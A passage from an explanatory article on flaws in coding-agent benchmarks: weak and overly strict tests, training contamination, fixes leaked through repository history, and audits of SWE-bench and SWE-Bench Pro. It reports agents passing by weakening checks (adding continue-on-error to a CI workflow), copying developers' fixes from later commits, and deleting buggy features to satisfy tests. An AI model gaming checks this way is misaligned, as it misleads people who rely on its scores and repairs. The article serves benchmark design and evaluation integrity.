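The researchers then regraded 11,041 accepted patches from the top 30 agents on the public leaderboard. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%), and the agents' scores fell by 14.6 percentage points on average. The leader's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

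At least one accepted patch failed the new tests in 251 of the 500 tasks. The tests from the first two steps caught such a patch in 190 tasks, adding step 3 raised the number to 198, and adding the mutants raised it to 251. Unchecked behavior therefore seems to be a bigger problem than code that never runs during testing, although the first batch of tests had probably already covered much of that code.

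Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. On a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the same procedure lowered scores by 16.5 points on average and rejected at least one patch in 97 tasks. The sample included only tasks that some agent had solved, so the count of 97 isn't comparable with the 251.

### When is a repair wrong?

Some of these rejections are debatable. In one Django issue, the requested change is to pass the database password to PostgreSQL's command-line program through the environment variable `PGPASSWORD`. Environment variables can hold only text, so the reference patch converts the password to text first. The developer's test uses a text password, but the strengthened test uses the number 123456, and 25 accepted patches fail it because they skip the conversion.

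These patches would break for a user who typed a numeric password into the settings without quotation marks. But the issue, as the researchers summarize it, doesn't mention such passwords, and they are probably rare. A strict reviewer would call the patches wrong, while others might call them correct apart from a minor omission. Published false-acceptance rates depend heavily on judgments like this.

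*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) gives an early estimate of how often checks accept wrong repairs. Three of the researchers compared 251 accepted patches, all from one agent that used GPT-4, with the developers' fixes. They judged 32 patches (12.75%) incorrect and 37 (14.74%) incomplete. Another 9 (3.59%) changed different files or functions from the developers' fixes, bringing the total to 31.08%. This last group is the weakest evidence, because a repair in a different file can still be correct.

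Wang, Pradel and Liu examined 877 accepted patches from three tools on SWE-bench Verified. They first ran all the developers' tests, not just those in the changed files, and ignored tests of coding style. On average, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed. Next, they had a model write tests that pass on the reference patch and fail on the tool's patch, or the reverse. They ran each test 20 times per patch to remove flaky ones. They found that 260 patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the reference patch.

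A difference isn't always a fault, so they read 77 of the 260. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issue didn't specify the behavior. In one undecided case, matplotlib crashed when a user tried to save a figure to a file with Python's pickle module. Both patches fix the crash. After the figure is reloaded, the developer's version keeps its link to its drawing area, while the repair tool's version leaves that link empty. The issue doesn't specify which behavior the user needs.

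| Work | Accepted patches | How the researchers looked for errors | Share judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues | 251 from one agent | Reading every patch | 12.75% incorrect, or 31.08% with incomplete and misplaced repairs |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | 877 from three tools | Running all the developers' tests | 7.8% |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | The same 877 | Adding generated tests and reading a sample | About 11% |
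| Yu, Zhu and colleagues | 584, all on 26 tasks with weak tests | Generated tests, with two people reviewing the differences | 15.7% |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues | 11,041 from 30 agents | Generated tests, improved with mutants | 19.78% |

The 7.8% figure is low because it counts only faults that existing tests can catch. Half of the 22 patches that people judged wrong had passed all those tests. The 11% estimate counts undecided patches as correct. If all of those patches were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%, so the 19.78% from the strengthened tests is within the plausible range.

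The 15.7% covers only patches for tasks already known to have weak tests, so it doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 12.75% excludes incomplete repairs, and the seaborn patch would probably count as one. It also excludes 82 patches that the researchers counted separately because the issue or its comments contained the solution.

All these figures are shares of the accepted patches. The *a* in the earlier formula for the pass rate is the share of wrong repairs that the oracle accepts, which can be much larger. The leading agent in SWE-ABS originally passed 394 tasks and failed 106. The stricter tests then rejected 83 of the 394. If all of these rejections were correct, the agent made 189 wrong repairs, and the original tests accepted 83 of them, or 44%.

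Mistakes in reading the test log can also let wrong repairs through. Yu, Zhu and colleagues found that SWE-bench's log reader mishandled test results that spanned two lines. For one Django test, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. After fixing the reader, they found 79 wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified that the original reader had accepted.

### New tests can be too strict

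Stricter tests can also reject correct repairs. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 (10.6%) had tests that enforced details of the reference patch. In one task, pytest crashed while displaying certain values. The developer's fix also shortens the displayed text to 42 characters, which the issue doesn't require. A generated test enforced this limit, so it would reject a repair that fixed the crash but displayed longer text.

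The researchers corrected these tests by hand, and the 19.78% comes from the corrected version. If they leave out the 53 tasks instead, the new tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2%. The lower figure is probably safer, because almost a quarter of the 2,184 rejections came from tasks whose tests had already been wrong once. Two of the researchers also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete fixes. But the categories didn't include "actually correct", so the sorting doesn't measure false rejections.

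The loosened tests can still favor particular wording. For an astropy error message, step 2 replaced a comparison of the whole sentence with a search for certain words, including "expected" and "found". A clear message that used "needed" and "got" instead would still fail. That seems acceptable here because the project's existing message already uses those words, but the same rule would be unfair for a new message.

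Test generators usually treat the reference patch as the right answer. This is risky because only 22 of the differences in the sample of 77 patches were clearly faults. A person should therefore review each new test that rejects a previously accepted patch, and keep it only if the issue or the project's existing behavior supports its requirement. The builder can also run the new tests on repairs that maintainers have already approved. If an approved repair fails, it's worth checking whether the test is too strict or the maintainer missed something.

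Running every existing test is an easier first step because it doesn't require writing new ones. It lowered the three tools' scores by 4.5 points on average. Builders still need to leave out flaky tests and, if they want to measure only whether the program works, tests of coding style.

### When the only check is that the code compiles

A compiler checks that code follows the language's rules and that its pieces fit together, but not that the program does what its developers intended. In ComBench, 146 of GPT-5's patches compiled and 82 were correct repairs, which is 56% of the patches that compiled and 41% of the tasks. The paper's abstract incorrectly gives 41% as the share of patches that are valid.

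One of GPT-5's wrong repairs is in OpenSSL, a library that many programs use for encrypted connections. When two computers connect, each sends the other a public key, and OpenSSL uses the keys to calculate a shared secret. If the calculation fails, OpenSSL records an error and sends the other computer an alert. The code that does this used the name `PROV_R_FAILED_DURING_DERIVATION`, which the compiler didn't recognize. According to a comment next to it, a failure here probably means that the public key was weak.

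GPT-5 replaced the unknown name with `ERR_R_INTERNAL_ERROR`, a general error code used nearby. Any defined code of the right type would have compiled. The developers instead rewrote the error handling to report a bad key. Li and colleagues count GPT-5's patch as wrong because it makes OpenSSL send a different, misleading alert. An administrator who saw it might look for a fault inside OpenSSL when the problem was the other computer's key.

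In another case, Bitcoin's code needed a type called `span`. GPT-5 included the version from the standard C++ library, but the project has its own version that works with an older C++ standard. The patch compiled in the job that had failed but could break under the project's other build settings. Compiling with all of those settings might expose this mistake. Catching the OpenSSL mistake would require a test that sends a weak key and checks the alert.

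The choice of check also changes the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4, working as an agent that could search the code and recompile, produced 131 patches that compiled. GPT-5, given the relevant files and a single attempt, produced 146. But reviewers judged 84 of Claude's patches and 82 of GPT-5's correct, a difference too small to show which setup is better. A ranking based only on compilation would put GPT-5 well ahead.

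Checks in older repair research also accepted wrong patches. Wang, Pradel and Liu mention an earlier study in which only 11 of 84 patches that passed the Defects4J tests were correct. In another, most of the accepted patches amounted to deleting the feature that contained the bug. Deleting code is an especially easy way to satisfy a compiler, so a compilation benchmark should also run the project's tests once the build succeeds. Li and colleagues had people judge the patches that compiled, which is more reliable but meant reading more than 1,000 of them.

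### When the only check is a passing workflow

A full CI workflow may compile the code, check its style and run its tests, so it usually checks more than a compiler or a short list of tests. But in CI-Repair-Bench a model can also edit the workflow. The GitHub Actions setting `continue-on-error` lets a job succeed even if one of its steps fails. If a model adds it to the test step, Splitbill's workflow passes even though the cent is still missing.

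Muna and colleagues allow a patch to change only existing files, so a model can't add a new settings file but can edit one that is already there. There seems to be no published figure for how many repairs pass by weakening a check.

Banning these edits would make some real failures impossible to repair, because developers have to update their workflows when GitHub retires old machines and tools. An edit that is a sensible repair in one project can hide a bug in another.

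| Edit | A reasonable repair if | Hides a problem if |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing on Python 3.8 | The project has dropped support for it | Users still need 3.8 and the program fails on it |
| Skip a test | The test needs a website that has closed | The test shows the lost cent |
| Exclude a file from the formatting check | Another program generates the file | Mira writes the file by hand |
| Raise the time limit for the tests | GitHub's machine has become slower | The latest change made Splitbill slow |

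A grader can handle most of this by running each patch twice. The first run uses the patch exactly as submitted and shows whether the repaired workflow works. The second replaces the tests, style settings and workflow with the versions in place after the developers' fix, and shows whether the code still meets the project's own checks. A patch that adds `continue-on-error` passes the first run and fails the second.

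This takes twice as many CI runs, and the second run can reject a good repair. For example, the developers may have moved the list of required libraries to a new file and changed the workflow to read it. A patch that repaired the old list would fail the second run because the new file doesn't exist. A person should review patches that pass only the first run before the benchmark counts them as wrong.

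The grader should also compare the tests that ran with those in the reference run. If 120 tests pass with the reference patch and 119 with the model's patch, one has disappeared or failed. Comparing test names is better than comparing totals, since a model could delete the 10.00 test and add one that always passes. Comparing the steps in the two logs can reveal a formatting check that no longer runs.

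Held-out tests, which the grader keeps outside the repository, give more protection because the model can't edit them. For Splitbill, the looser checks described earlier would be enough. The grader has to run them with its own command, since a model could change the one in the workflow.

Finally, a reviewer should read the workflow edits in accepted repairs and judge whether each one removes a check that the project still needs. This isn't much work, since no model made more successful repairs on CI-Repair-Bench than GPT-5-mini, with 107, and probably only some of those touch the workflow. The benchmark can then report how many repairs passed by removing a needed check, a figure that is currently missing.

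### Asking whether a maintainer would accept it

A repair can pass every test and still be too messy for the project to accept. METR, a research organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, studied this problem in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks, along with 47 of the original human fixes. The maintainers didn't know who had written each patch. The newest model that wrote patches was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

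The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a 34% acceptance rate would become 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted acceptance rates were about 24 percentage points below their SWE-bench scores.

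This doesn't mean that half of the accepted patches were wrong, because the maintainers also rejected patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards. The models had no chance to respond to comments as a human contributor would. The maintainers couldn't see any CI results, and METR told them to overlook missing tests.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks. Each task has a list of criteria, and the maintainer marks the ones that would block a merge. A repair that fails any of the marked criteria scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets.

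Some criteria are ordinary tests, which the grader adds to the project and runs. Others limit which files a repair may change or how large it may be. Any tests the model writes must fail on the broken code, which shows that they can detect the bug. A language model judges readability and style. For tasks with many possible solutions, another model adjusts the tests to fit the names and wording in the repair. This should reduce false rejections, but the adjustment could also remove a requirement by mistake.

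The benchmark's creators also test their own grading. With Devin's help, they write a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution and try to get it accepted. They then write a correct solution that differs from the reference to see whether it fails.

Maintainers' preferences can also be very strict. In one task, the model must create a function for warning messages and use it throughout a C++ program. For a message with several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 called the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output is identical, but the patch fails a blocking criterion because a later change to the function could send the lines to different places. This is a weakness, but some maintainers would probably accept the patch and fix it later. A FrontierCode score therefore measures agreement with particular maintainers as well as correctness.

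Lu and colleagues say their benchmark has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro. Elsewhere in the announcement, the 81% refers to all misclassifications, which would include false rejections. Cognition made the comparison itself and doesn't plan to publish the tasks, so outsiders can't easily check either claim.

The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each of the 150 tasks, or over 6,000 hours in total, about three years of full-time work for one person. Reviewing a random sample of accepted patches takes far less time. Two maintainers who read 100 patches could estimate how many are wrong and how many are merely untidy, as long as they record the two separately.

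Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, adds more blocking criteria and puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug everywhere it occurs. Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score, 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the project's merged change, partly because reviewers had found subtle faults in that change. One of these faults was a security vulnerability, which Cognition reported to the project's maintainers.

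## Answers that leak through training data or the repository

A model can pass even a fair and thorough test without working out the repair. Suppose Splitbill has become a benchmark task. Mira's fix has been public on GitHub since she merged it, so a model may have been trained on it, which researchers call contamination. The user who reported the lost cent may have added "you could give the leftover cent to the first person", which puts the fix in the task description. Or the model's copy of the repository may still contain Mira's later commits, where the model can look up her patch. Each of these leaks raises the pass rate, but they need different checks and safeguards.

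### What models remember

After finding signs of contamination in GPT-5.2, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified.

GPT-5 questioned the model being tested and had each task's identifier, description, reference patch and tests. It got 15 turns per task and could change its approach after each answer, for example by rewording the question or writing the first words of the model's reply. A judge model looked in each reply for details of the task that the questions hadn't supplied, and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". In the strong cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

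All three models reproduced a fix or parts of the task text for at least some tasks, but some of the published examples are more convincing than others. The strongest is from Gemini, which received only the identifier of a Django task about usernames that end in a line break and returned details of the issue, the file, the line numbers and the corrected search pattern.

GPT-5.2 was given part of one sentence from another Django issue and wrote from memory the condition that the developers had added, `if username is None or password is None`. Although OpenAI calls this the exact patch, the model placed the check too early, before Django looks for the username under a custom field name, so it would turn away people who log in with an email address in such a field.

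Claude quoted a comment and the four lines below it from astropy, all of which the fix deletes. Those lines were in astropy's public code before the fix, and the question had already described the behavior that the fix stops, so the example shows that Claude had read astropy's source code, but not necessarily the fix.

### Why memory hides unfair tests

In a third Django task, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 and that the code it was working on might predate it, then implemented the parameter. This knowledge probably came from Django's public release notes, so a model can benefit without having seen the benchmark.

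Normally, a test that demands an unstated name makes nearly every model fail, and this warns the builder that something is wrong. If a few models have read the fix, they pass, and the task looks hard but fair. The error also favors the models with the most exposure. Let *f* be the share of tasks with such tests, *s* a model's success rate on the fair tasks, and *m* the share of the unfair tasks whose hidden details it remembers. Then

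score = (1 − *f*)*s* + *fm*

With *f* = 16% and *s* = 90%, a model that has memorized none of the hidden details scores 75.6%, and an equally skilled model that has memorized a quarter of them scores 79.6%. Loosening the tests would remove most of this gap, because any sensible name would then pass.

### What a probe can't measure

OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model reproduced. Even a full count wouldn't show how much memorization inflates the scores, because a model that can reproduce a patch might have solved the task anyway. A model may also have learned from its training data which file to edit, even if it can't reproduce the patch. OpenAI also left out reasoning models, which usually get the highest scores.

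*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tests models for leaked knowledge of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Human experts split each issue into pieces, from broad to specific, and showed them to a model one round at a time. The model had no access to the code, the reference patch or the tests. After each round, the experts checked whether its answer contained details of the task that it hadn't yet been shown. Every model showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled the patch or the tests on more than 18%.

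The 65% probably includes some good guesses, because a model that knows Django well can often name the right file from a vague complaint. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which models recalled file paths from their training data up to 76% of the time, but also got up to 53% right for outside files. The difference is better evidence of memory than the 76% is, but it is only a rough estimate because the two maximums may come from different models.

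*Cross-Context Verification* proposes another sign of memorization, which is that a model gives the same answer in several separate sessions. A model that reasons should vary its answers. The method doesn't need the word probabilities that some older detectors use, so it works on models whose makers don't reveal them. But a model that reasons well will also repeat itself when a bug has only one natural fix, so the check needs comparison tasks that are equally simple and that the model can't have seen.

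### Issues that contain the solution

In *SWE-bench+* (2024), Aleithan and colleagues set aside 82 patches, 32.67% of the successful ones they examined, because the issue or its comments contained the solution. *SWE-Bench++* describes this leak as either the correct code or a direct pointer to it. The percentage is a share of one agent's successful patches, not of all SWE-bench tasks. A solution in the comments could help only if the agent's software passed the comments to the model.

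*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) notes that success rates fall by more than half once researchers filter out leaked solutions and weak tests. The SWE-bench+ counts are consistent with that drop, since only about 91 of the 251 successes remain after removing the 82 leaked tasks and the 78 patches judged wrong, incomplete or misplaced. But that agent used GPT-4, and there seems to be no similar count for current models. They can solve many more tasks unaided, so their scores should depend less on leaked solutions.

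Users often suggest fixes in real bug reports, and a tool that can use a good suggestion is helpful. But when a task description includes such a suggestion, the score is weak evidence that the model can find the cause by itself. A benchmark builder can search each description for lines that the reference patch adds and ask a model to look for paraphrased solutions. Labeling the affected tasks instead of deleting them lets readers compare pass rates with and without those tasks.

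The same answer can leak in more than one way. The description that Gemini recalled for the username task specifies the new pattern. If Gemini recalled it correctly, a model could have learned the answer in training or read it in the issue.

### The fix in the repository's history

Resetting a repository's files to an old commit can leave later commits in the copy, and an agent that reads the history may find the developers' fix. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, this happened in SWE-bench and later in SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026, partly because OpenAI's probe had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in it. But the probe tested what models remember, so it couldn't detect a fix left in the repository.

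Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*. They ran models five times on each of the 731 public SWE-Bench Pro tasks, first in the published containers and then in copies with the same files but no later history. The table shows the average pass rates for six of the models.

| Model | Published containers | Later history removed | Change in points |
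|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | −3.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8% | 43.4% | −14.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | −6.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.6% | 53.7% | −0.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | +0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 50.0% | −3.7 |

Most of the other models' scores barely changed. The paper gives 6.9 points as the largest inflation, but its own figures for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder Next show a drop twice as large. Removing the later history also changes the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 2.9 points higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in the published containers, but 3.1 points lower without that history. Each score has a margin of about 1.6 points, so neither gap is large, but anyone who compared the two models on the published containers would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

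Gupta and colleagues also counted the runs in which a model displayed the exact commit with the fix and then passed. The figure was 5.3% for GPT-5.4, more than the 3.3 points it lost, so it would probably have solved some of those tasks anyway. The count is a minimum, because a model can also learn the fix from neighboring commits.

How much a model gains from the leak depends on whether it tends to check the history. When the researchers instructed four Qwen models to check the history before editing any file, Qwen3.6 27B scored 66.8%, compared with 49.7% when there was no later history to find. Careful developers routinely check a file's history, so an agent can benefit from the leak without trying to cheat.

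VentureBeat reported in May 2026 on a similar audit by Datacurve, which labeled a run as cheated if the agent had read the answer instead of solving the task. Datacurve had an interest in the result because it makes a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, but Gupta and colleagues found the same leak independently.

In June, the testing company Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* records the swap but gives no reason. The Decoder, in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, reported that Artificial Analysis found SWE-Bench Pro gameable because some models had copied solutions from the commit history. Consistent with that report, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to private test sets in its general index of model ability in September "to prevent gaming".

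After the swap, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the coding index and passed Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Closing the leak may explain some of this change, but DeepSWE also has different tasks and tests, so the new ranking isn't enough to tell how much the leak had mattered.

### Closing off the working environment

Evaluators have removed the history in several ways:

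- Epoch AI deletes everything after the date of the original issue.
- Gupta and colleagues keep the history up to the starting commit, so a model can still find out why a developer wrote a line.
- Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes replacing the whole history with a single commit and restoring the original at grading time. This also hides the legitimate part of the history, and the original stays elsewhere in the container, where an agent might find it. The organization warns that its fixes may not be comprehensive.
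- *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bans two common commands for viewing history. If an agent's software can't block them, any successful run that used one counts as a failure.

Deleting the later commits seems better than banning the commands that read them, because a ban leaves the commits in place and a model can read them in other ways. With a ban, a model that looked only at old commits and then solved the task honestly would also fail.

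The fix is also on the internet, so Epoch AI gives the models no network access, while the Center for AI Safety blocks GitHub's main addresses. Blocking one site is weaker, since a package server may offer a newer release of the project that includes the fix. But a full block also stops the model from opening screenshots or other discussions that some issues link to. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better* treats this loss as less serious than the risk of a leak.

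Artificial Analysis instead lets agents use the internet on FrontierCode tasks. A program scans each run, and any attempt that fetched the developers' pull request or solution code scores zero. A language model judges doubtful cases. On Terminal-Bench, another benchmark in the index, an agent may read a library's documentation, and its attempt still counts if it searches for the solution, finds nothing and then works it out. Allowing internet access is closer to how developers work, but this approach depends on the scanner and the judge catching every copied answer, and neither can detect what the tested model remembers from training.

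### Fresh tasks

The obvious protection against contamination is to use issues that are newer than the model. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench both collect new tasks continuously. SWE-rebench also compares each issue's date with each model's release date and marks results that include older issues. The release date is a stricter cutoff than the date the training data ends, which companies don't always publish.

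Badertdinov and colleagues compared scores on SWE-bench Verified with scores on SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025. DeepSeek's December 2024 model fell from 35.2% to 21.9%, Meta's Llama 3.3 from 18.1% to 11.2%, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B from 11.3% to 9.3%. These drops don't isolate the effect of contamination, because the two sets also differ in their projects and in how their tasks were chosen. People screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while a program collected the new ones, and Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some of these may have poor descriptions or be unsolvable from the issue alone.

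Comparing two models on both sets removes some of this problem, since any difference in difficulty affects both of them. DeepSeek's March 2025 model scored 39.7% on SWE-bench Verified, 4.5 points above the December version. On the fresh tasks it scored 21.3%, slightly below the December version's 21.9%. The extra inflation of the newer model is roughly

(39.7 − 21.3) − (35.2 − 21.9) = 18.4 − 13.3 = 5.1 points

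This suggests that the newer model's gain was specific to the old benchmark. But the cause could be training on similar tasks rather than on the answers, and the fresh scores have a standard error of 1 to 1.4 points. The calculation also can't show how inflated the December model's score already was, because SWE-bench had been public for a year by then.

Scores can differ by a few points even between two fresh sets of tasks. GPT-4.1 fell from 31.1% on the January 2025 tasks to 26.7% on the March and April ones, while Llama 3.3 rose from 8.2% to 11.2%. A four-point drop on newer tasks is therefore weak evidence of contamination unless several comparable models show no such drop.

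Fresh tasks also become old as new models are released. The March tasks were new to a model released in February 2025, but they predate one released in late 2026. Badertdinov and colleagues included their benchmark tasks in a public dataset designed for training coding agents, so later models may well have trained on them. A builder therefore has to keep collecting tasks, and a batch that covers only a month or two is small. On 100 tasks, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, which could easily hide a 5-point inflation.

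### Private code and canary strings

Another way to guard against leaks is to use code that was never public. SWE-Bench Pro draws on both public and private repositories. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Running the same models on the private part could show how much of that rise carries over to unseen code, although the private projects may differ in difficulty.

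Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes tasks from production code that the company licensed from other businesses. The best of eight systems, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, solved 38.8%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was second with 33.8%. The scores may be low because the code is unfamiliar, but the tasks, such as repairing tax calculations that involve several outside services, are also hard. Each system attempted only ten tasks, eight times each, so first and second place differ by four runs out of 80.

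Private tasks can leak too, because testing a model on a company's servers means sending the company the code and instructions and trusting it not to train on them. Outsiders also can't inspect private tasks for unfair tests. Even so, evaluators are moving toward them. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that private test sets or held-out answers now make up 60% of its general index.

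A public benchmark can include a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets companies find the benchmark's files and remove them from training data. OpenAI recommends adding one and password-protecting the files. But Mira's original issue and commit don't contain the string, and neither do Django's release notes, so filtering out the benchmark leaves the sources it was made from in the training data. A canary can also help an agent find the answers online. Artificial Analysis tells its judge to fail any Terminal-Bench run that finds the solution by searching for the string.

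No single safeguard is enough, so it makes sense to publish what each one changed. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every leaderboard to show its leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset. Gupta and colleagues ask for scores without the later repository history, or at least a report of how often models had access to it.

### CI benchmarks collected in early 2025

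Muna and colleagues tested CI-Repair-Bench on a version of GPT-4o-mini released in July 2024, which can't have seen fixes from early 2025 in training. A model released in late 2026 may have seen them, so a higher score could reflect skill, memorization or both. The ten tasks the benchmark shares with Long Code Arena have been public since 2024.

Models are probably less likely to have memorized a reformatted file in agno than a well-known Django fix that appears in release notes and discussions. But a model trained on the current version of a file can reproduce the repaired lines without having memorized the commit.

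Answers to dependency failures leak in a subtler way. Suppose a new release of Splitbill's table library broke the program in February 2025. A model trained a year later may have read dozens of complaints about that release and know to install the older one. This knowledge is useful, but a developer whose workflow breaks today needs help with a release the model was not trained on. Old dependency tasks will therefore become easier for newer models and overstate how well those models handle new failures.

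The log can also contain the fix. A C++ compiler may suggest the right name for a misspelled one, and a formatting tool can print the exact change needed. Developers see the same log, so the benchmark builder doesn't need to remove these hints, but can label such tasks and report them separately.

Answers in the repository matter more now than when Muna and colleagues ran their experiments, because their one-patch procedure gave the model little chance to explore. An agent that can search the repository might find the passing commit if it is still there. BugSwarm's containers reproduce both the failing and the passing run, so an evaluator must keep the agent from reaching the repaired version.

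To keep a CI benchmark useful, its builder could collect new failures every month with the same filters and run one older model on every batch as a reference. Each batch also needs the same mix of failure types, since a different mix can move a score by several points even without contamination. If the newest model beats the older one by 15 points on the 2025 tasks but by only 6 on a matched new batch, memorization or dated knowledge is a likely reason for the smaller lead.

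## Auditing a finished benchmark

Researchers found many of the strict tests, weak tests and leaked fixes described in the last three sections only after the benchmarks were in wide use, when they re-examined the finished tasks. An auditor can read the tasks, have language models read them, or do both, but the result depends heavily on which tasks the auditor chooses.

### What human screening catches

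SWE-bench Verified came from an audit of 1,699 tasks, which OpenAI announced in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), a paper on automating such audits, reports that 93 professional Python engineers took part and estimates that human labeling takes about an hour and costs $100 per task. At that price, labeling the 21,336 tasks in SWE-rebench would cost about $2.1 million.

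The screening worked much better on some flaws than on others. Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, read all 500 tasks and their GitHub discussions and found 68 (13.6%) where the pull request and the issue don't match. They also had two people label SWE-Gym, a set of 2,438 Python tasks that hadn't gone through such screening, and 44.3% had a mismatch.

| Mismatch | SWE-Gym | SWE-bench Verified |
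|---|---|---|
| The tests demand an exact message or value that the issue doesn't give | 15.9% | 0.2% |
| The issue lacks details that came up later in the discussion | 14.0% | 3.6% |
| The pull request does more than the issue asks | 17.6% | 4.4% |
| The developer's own fix was faulty or incomplete | 6.2% | 6.0% |

An engineer can spot a vague issue by reading the task, but would have to search the project's later pull requests to learn whether the developer's fix itself needed repair. In one sympy task, the fix solved the reported problem but made other tests fail at random, and the project corrected it in a second pull request.

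The 13.6% isn't a count of unfair tasks since, for example, an incomplete fix can still come with sound tests. The 0.2% is probably too low. It represents one task, about an astropy error message, but the Django task whose date field must return exactly "0-0-0" also seems to fit the definition. The two models in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* flagged far more of these tasks for strict tests of all kinds.

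### How OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in place of SWE-bench Verified. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* described an audit of that benchmark's 731 public tasks:

1. An automatic filter went through the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests. It flagged 286 tasks (39%) as possibly broken.
2. Agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the repository, so they could check whether the project's conventions settled a detail that the description left out. A researcher read their summaries, made the final decision and marked 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the 731).
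3. Separately, five trained engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks. Each formed a view from the description, the tests and the reference patch before looking at the filter's analysis. They passed on disagreements for further review, and marked 249 tasks as broken (34.1%).

The reviewers sorted the flaws into four categories:

- **Overly strict tests** enforce details of the implementation that the description doesn't mention.
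- **Underspecified prompts** leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that a solver couldn't reasonably infer.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little, so incomplete repairs pass.
- **Misleading prompts** point to the wrong behavior or contradict the tests. In an example that The Decoder picked out, the description asks for one space and the test expects two.

The engineers' and agents' labels for the type of flaw overlapped in 74% of cases. The two reviews agreed more closely on whether a task was broken, since "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a task that the agents had marked. The 74% may slightly overstate agreement on the type of flaw, because engineers often chose several labels for one task, which makes overlap more likely.

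The largest difference was over low-coverage tests. Engineers chose this as the main flaw for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks) and the agents for 4.1% (about 30). That gap of 39 tasks is most of the 49-task difference between the two totals, although some tasks may have moved from one category to another. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

### The tasks that nobody reviewed

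OpenAI divided the number of broken tasks by all 731 tasks, but its engineers read only 286, so this counts the other 445 as sound. If 10% of those 445 are broken, the engineers' total rises from 34% to about 40%, and if 20% are, to about 46%. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it was more likely to miss tasks with weak tests, because models tend to pass those tasks.

The audit may also have overcounted broken tasks. The engineers reviewed only tasks that a filter had flagged, and reviewers who expect to find a fault may find one more readily. Mixing in unflagged tasks without telling the engineers would have tested for this and measured what the filter missed. If they had reviewed a random 100 of the 445 unflagged tasks and marked 10 as broken, the true share of broken tasks would probably be between 5% and 17% among the unflagged tasks, and between 37% and 45% across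 the whole benchmark.

The audit also covers only the public tasks. CodingFleet's *SWE-bench Pro Explained* lists 1,865 tasks in the full benchmark, so the 30% estimate does not cover the other 1,134.

### The repaired version

A separate team has since released SWE-Bench Pro Verified. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, the team collected 119 public tasks already reported as faulty and revised 102 of them. In 75 of these, the tests were too narrow because they required particular strings, types, orderings or edge-case behavior that the description didn't specify.

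Starting from public reports saves a lot of reading but misses flaws that nobody has noticed. The 102 revised tasks are 14% of the public set, less than half of what OpenAI's engineers marked. The two models in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* flagged 31% of the 656 tasks outside that group of 75. The repaired benchmark therefore probably still contains many strict tests, though nobody has measured how often the models wrongly flag good SWE-Bench Pro tasks.

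### Did OpenAI have a motive?

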